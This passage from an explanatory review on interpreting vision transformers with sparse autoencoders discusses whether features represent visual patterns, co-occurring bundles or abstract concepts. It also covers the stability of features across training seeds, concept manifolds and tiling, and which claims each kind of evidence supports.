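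The SAEs also score much lower beyond the top patches. About four in five of the patches that most strongly activate the Matryoshka SAE's features belong to the right class, but its mean average precision is only 0.32. The features may miss many patches of their class, fire on patches of other classes, or both. Some of the misses may occur because a class is split across several features, since Stevens, Beattie and colleagues matched each class to only one.

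The result is encouraging for transfer. For nearly half of ADE20K's classes, a single feature could pick out the class reasonably well, even though the SAEs were trained on ImageNet, not ADE20K. But the researchers chose each feature using ADE20K's labels, so the result doesn't show whether names based on ImageNet patches would still fit.

In a second experiment, they trained an SAE on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested it on 4,600 others in which people had labelled ten body parts, including the head, eye and dorsal fin. Mean average precision was 0.61, and nine of the ten parts scored at least 0.3. Parts that covered fewer patches had worse matches. Klotz and colleagues saw the same problem with a rare label, "purple underparts": none of the top four birds had the attribute. A researcher who finds no good feature for a rare concept should therefore check how often it appeared in the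 SAE's training images before concluding that the backbone doesn't represent it.

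## Deciding whether a feature is an abstract concept

Researchers can use labels to check whether a feature fires on fish fins, but no dataset labels what a skyline, a flag and a pavement have in common. A feature may fire on such varied images for one of three reasons. The images may share a visual pattern that the researcher hasn't noticed. They may be a bundle, a set of sights that the backbone has learned to group because they occur in the same photographs or under similar captions. Or the feature may represent an abstract concept, in which case it should also fire on images that fit the concept but don't look like the earlier examples or usually occur with them.

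### Where the explanations disagree

Suppose the images that activate a feature most strongly show iced cakes, balloons and wrapped presents. The feature might respond to glossy, brightly coloured surfaces, to a set of objects often seen at parties, or to the concept of a birthday.

| Test | Picture | Glossy, bright surfaces | Bundle of party sights | Birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar instance | Astronauts singing around a tortilla with a torch stuck in it | silent | silent or weak | fires |
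| Near miss in appearance | A shelf of nail varnish | fires | silent | silent |
| Near miss by association | Balloons outside a car showroom | fires | fires | silent |
| Change of style | A pencil sketch of a child blowing out candles | silent | fires | fires |
| Written words | "Happy birthday" in plain black type | silent | fires | may fire |

If the feature fires on the sketch and the printed words, it probably doesn't represent a visual pattern. But a bundle would also pass both tests, because photographs of parties often include banners and many birthday cards are drawings. Only the astronauts and the showroom can distinguish a bundle from the concept. The showroom is the more dependable test because nobody knows everything in CLIP's training images. If the feature fires on a picture that seems new, CLIP may still have learned from something similar.

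A feature might also activate at 8 on parties and at 1 on the showroom. That fits the concept fairly well, but it also fits a bundle in which each sight adds a little to the activation. A researcher can show that one explanation predicts the activations better than the others, but can rarely rule the others out.

### What to expect at each depth

Some explanations are more likely than others at a given layer. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained with class labels. They named and sorted about 6,600 features by hand, 200 from each layer, using the patches, images and classes that activated each feature most strongly.

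| Depth | Common kinds of feature | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | colours, lines, positions | an L-shaped corner, a curve at one angle |
| Middle layers | properties that are hard to put into words | the space between two objects, vanishing points |
| Late layers | objects and their parts | a cat's face, a signboard |

Features in very early layers can depend on how the image is divided into patches as well as on what it shows. The corner feature, for example, fires only when the corner lines up with the patch grid, and not when the same corner is split between patches.

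Features that respond to position can be mistaken for abstract concepts. In the early layers, some features fire on a particular row, column or patch almost regardless of what it shows. The top images for such a feature would have no subject in common, but a researcher could easily read a theme into them. Kim and colleagues found these features by measuring how well a patch's position predicts whether the feature fires. A simple check is to average a feature's activation at each position over many images.

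In a blind comparison, Kim and colleagues and 16 non-experts found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. Interpretability was generally lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones, so a middle-layer feature that is hard to name may represent something consistent that people have no word for.

One middle-layer feature fires on the foreheads of various animals, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that ViTs learn abstract representations. The feature does ignore many differences between species, but it may be responding to the visual pattern of fur between two eyes rather than to the concept of a forehead. Testing it on foreheads without fur, such as those of frogs and bald men, would help distinguish the two explanations.

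*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also provides examples of bundles. It traces which features lead the model to predict each of seven ImageNet classes, and looks for features representing things that tend to accompany the object. According to its appendix, these included bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. Two of the features had labels that were already bundles: "house/river" for gondolas and "tennis court/player" for rackets. The model could learn these features from photographs alone, since the paired sights often appear in the same picture.

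### Features that respond to writing

A printed word looks nothing like the thing it names, so a feature that fires on both is unlikely to represent a visual pattern. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* reports a PatchSAE feature that detects the word "MILK" in ImageNet photographs and describes such features as multimodal.

The published evidence for this feature covers only the word "MILK". A purely visual detector for the shapes of those four letters would explain that evidence just as well. To test for the concept, one could show the model a glass of milk and a French carton marked "LAIT", with signs reading "SILK" and "MILL" as near misses. Even if the feature fired on the glass and the carton, it might represent a bundle of the word and the drink, because the two appear together in ordinary photographs of milk cartons.

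In 2021, before SAEs were applied to vision models, researchers at OpenAI described "multimodal neurons" in a convolutional version of CLIP. The best-known one responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to real spiders and to the written word "spider". The researchers also found that sticking a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as an iPod.

The Spider-Man neuron clearly responded to more than one visual pattern, but it is weaker evidence for an abstract concept. Spider-Man and spiders share a word as well as a theme, as one would expect if captions had led the model to group them.

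### Whether abstraction needs captions

Stevens and colleagues argue that CLIP has features for countries and crashes because training on captions leads it to group images that look different but have similar meanings. In their view, DINOv2 lacks such features because its training has no such signal. They call this explanation a hypothesis at one point but state it as a finding in their conclusion. They also suggest that human-like visual abstraction may require more than one kind of data or supervision.

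But DINOv2 was also trained on different images, which may have included few Brazilian flags. So it could lack a Brazil feature because of those images as much as because it had no captions.

Later evidence suggests that some kinds of abstraction don't need captions. In the appendix of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the mix of feature types at each depth is similar in DINOv2, CLIP and the ViT trained with class labels. DINOv2 is the more informative comparison with CLIP, because class labels are a simple form of language. The paper also describes features for letters and numerals in the label-trained ViT, and one for the characters on typewriter keys in DINOv2. A backbone can evidently learn to recognise writing without captions, although this is much easier than recognising a particular word.

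In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that DINOv3, which also learns without captions, represents lighting and shadows separately from the objects in a scene. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving a virtual sun around them. A small group of directions in DINOv3's activations followed the scene's brightness at every height of the sun, consistently across the objects.

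Lighting is abstract in that it doesn't depend on which object the picture shows, but it is still a visible property. A country is abstract in a stronger sense, since its flag and its coastline need not look alike. There is evidence that backbones trained without captions have features that are abstract in the weaker sense, but the best examples of the stronger sense still come from CLIP.

The training objectives make this difference plausible. DINOv2 learns to match crops of the same image, so a picture of a flag on a beach could teach it to associate the two, but nothing comparable in its training would link a flag to a skyline if they never appear together. A fairer experiment would train two backbones on the same images, one with captions and one without, and search both dictionaries using the same pictures of countries.

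### What a shared caption can explain

Even if captions are the cause, they may produce bundles of things that share a caption word rather than concepts. If people caption a skyline, a flag and a pavement with "Brazil", CLIP's training is likely to give the vectors for all three a component in the same direction, which an SAE can learn as a feature. Stevens and colleagues report that the Germany feature also fires on the national team's shirts and on Oktoberfest, which people would often caption with the country's name.

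If a feature follows the word, it should fire on some things that have little to do with the country. A bowl of Brazil nuts would be a good test for the Brazil feature. An unremarkable street in the Brazilian interior would be another, because a feature that follows the word should be less likely to fire on it. The street fits the concept, but few people would caption it with "Brazil" unless they were travelling. Fry's "Turkey" feature is an even better test case, because its name has two unrelated meanings in English. If it fires on a roast turkey, it probably follows the word.

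It is reasonable to argue that a concept of Brazil consists of little more than knowing which things go with Brazil, since no visible property makes a place Brazilian. The argument is much weaker for crashes, because a crash can be defined as one thing hitting another, regardless of what people write in captions. A feature that fired on ambulances and tow trucks but not on a skateboarder hitting a lamp post would represent a set of things associated with crashes, however varied its top examples were.

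### Training the SAE again

A feature might also be specific to one SAE rather than a property of the backbone, as Paulo and Belrose's results for language models suggest. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, November 2026) tested vision backbones and compared what the features do as well as their directions.

Li trained five SAEs from different random starts, or seeds, in each of three settings. For each feature in one SAE, Li found the best match in another by comparing decoder directions. Li then removed each of the two features separately from the backbone's activations and measured how the final output changed. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the original feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the error is

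$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

with both sums taken over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a match that changes the output in the same direction but by half as much just passes.

| Backbone and layer | Features in the SAE | Matched pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
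| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

SigLIP is the predecessor of SigLIP 2. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features or matched features to an SAE with random directions, so the pass rates are far above chance.

A larger dictionary seems to lower the pass rate. On layer 11 of DINOv2, an SAE with 6,144 features had a pass rate of 41%, compared with 70% for one with half as many. At the same dictionary size, layer 6 had a much lower pass rate than layer 11, but its SAEs also had far more features active on each token, so depth may not be the cause. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and one trained on all of ImageNet might be more or less stable.

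Two features can have almost the same direction and still fail, because they fire on different patches. Li measured this at the layer where the SAE was trained, using the error

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations over all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $r = 1$ and $c = 0.98$, features with $\rho = 0.9$ have an error of about 0.24 and would probably pass. With $\rho = 0.6$, the error is 0.82. This calculation correctly predicted the result for the final output in about 99% of pairs.

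It is less clear whether a feature's name changes from one SAE to another. Li tried to name features using the object outlines in COCO, but could reliably name only 64 of the 1,920 sampled. When both features in a pair had names, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed. The same name may therefore fit two features even if removing them has different effects. But the named features are a small and unusual group, and Li draws no conclusion about names.

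Stability and abstraction are separate properties. A feature for the colour yellow could recur in every SAE without being an abstract concept. A crash feature found in only one of five SAEs might still fire on every kind of crash, but it would be poor evidence that the backbone itself represents crashes as a single concept.

### Stable dictionaries and shared features

Several methods are designed to make dictionaries more consistent between runs. Archetypal SAEs build each direction from a mixture of real activation vectors, which limits how far runs can diverge. Li reports that Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced the stability of these SAEs to how they are initialised and how researchers measure stability. Li also describes a method by Choi and colleagues (2026) that makes features more consistent by optimising the activations for each input and changing how the dictionary is trained. Greater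 stability would make feature names easier to compare between runs, but a method can gain stability by restricting what the dictionary can learn.

Another response is to look for features that several backbones share. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained with class labels. Each backbone has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same features. Each training step encodes one backbone's activations into feature activations, and each decoder is trained to reconstruct its own backbone's activations from them.

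The reconstructions explained between 59% and 77% of the variance when the input and target came from the same backbone, and between 25% and 45% when they came from different ones. Much of what the dictionary learned is therefore common to all three backbones, but a lot of each backbone's activity cannot be recovered from another's. Thasarathan and colleagues also found features specific to DINOv2.

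The examples of shared features include yellow, bolts, thin objects, dog faces, animal jaws and the faces in a group of animals. DINOv2 learned without captions, so the features for jaws and faces are further evidence that captions aren't necessary for recognising the same part across different animals. However, none of the examples is a country or an event, so we can't tell from them whether DINOv2 has abstractions of that kind.

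Joint training encourages shared features, so finding them is weaker evidence than finding the same feature in separately trained SAEs. Still, the dictionary did reconstruct one backbone's activations from another's, which requires the two to have something in common.

### Concepts that need several directions

An SAE gives each feature a single direction, but some concepts vary along a curve or a surface, which researchers call a manifold. For example, suppose the backbone represents the angle $\theta$ of a curved line by the vector $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so that the possible angles form a circle. A feature with direction (1, 0) that fires when its dot product with this vector exceeds 0.9 covers only angles within 26° of zero. Covering the whole circle takes seven such features. Each would look narrow, and none would represent curves in general.

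Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this arrangement tiling. Ideally, an SAE would use a small, fixed group of features whose directions together span the whole manifold. In the language model Llama 3.1-8B, they found something between the two, with many overlapping features that each covered part of a concept. For calendar years, some features fired on years with the same last digit, while others depended on the decade.

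Their experiments with a real model used only language, but vision models show similar tiling. Kim and colleagues found features in an early ViT layer that each respond to curves at one angle and together cover every angle. Fel and colleagues examined similar features in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and replaced them with a single block that covered curves at all orientations. A block is a small group of directions that the SAE switches on or off together. If $z_g$ is the vector of activations in block $g$, its length $\lVert z_g \rVert$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and its individual values show where the image falls within the concept. In the circle example, $z_g$ would have two values and a length of 1 at every angle.

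On artificial data with known manifolds, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues allowed each block up to 16 dimensions, but blocks used only about three on average. If concepts in vision backbones typically span about three dimensions, an ordinary one-dimensional feature will often capture only part of a concept.

Tiling, like splitting and absorption, can make a feature look narrower than the concept the backbone represents. If a school bus feature doesn't fire on drawings of school buses, a researcher should check whether neighbouring features do, and whether the features together cover school buses with few false positives.

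Tiling could also explain why SAEs differ between runs, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest. One SAE might have a feature for angles from 0° to 50°, while another has features for −25° to 25° and for 25° to 75°. Both SAEs cover the circle, but no feature in the second matches the one in the first. Adding the second SAE's two features doesn't reproduce it, because they cover twice the range and are weakest at 25°, where the first feature is strongest. This may be why combining several features barely improved the pass rates in Li's study. In DINOv2's layer 6, for example, the best weighted combinations raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

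A block may not represent a single concept either. One DINOv3 block covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, and synthesised images change smoothly from leaves to florets across it. The block could represent a family of vegetables, a range of crinkly textures, or two concepts that happen to be adjacent. Fel and colleagues found that the best block for an ImageNet class usually detected it better than the best single feature, which suggests that blocks are useful units. But researchers would still need to test each block on near misses and unfamiliar instances to decide what it represents.

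### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

For the hypothetical birthday feature, each kind of evidence would support a different claim.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The top 16 images show birthdays | "Its strongest activations in this probe set are on birthdays" |
| Random images from every activation band also show birthdays | "It fires mainly on birthdays in this collection" |
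| It fires on new photographs of birthdays and rarely on near misses or random images | "It detects birthdays in photographs, with this recall and precision" |
| The same holds for drawings and other datasets | "It detects birthdays in these styles and datasets" |
| Removing the cake or the candles from a picture lowers its activation | "It depends on these parts of the picture" |
| Removing the feature changes the model's predictions about birthdays | "The model uses it for this task" |
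| It fires on unfamiliar kinds of birthday and not on party sights in other settings | "It represents the concept of a birthday better than the patterns and bundles tested" |
| Features with the same scope and effects appear in SAEs trained from other seeds | "The backbone, and not just this SAE, has a feature for birthdays" |

A feature can have the evidence in a later row without the evidence in an earlier one. Most of the stable features in Li's study have the evidence in the last row, but they have no name and so no evidence for any of the claims about meaning. The MILK feature has only the first kind of evidence, and only for the written word. The evidence for the CLIP crash feature is not enough for the third row, so "fires on these pictures of crashes and damaged metal" is a safer description than "represents accidents".
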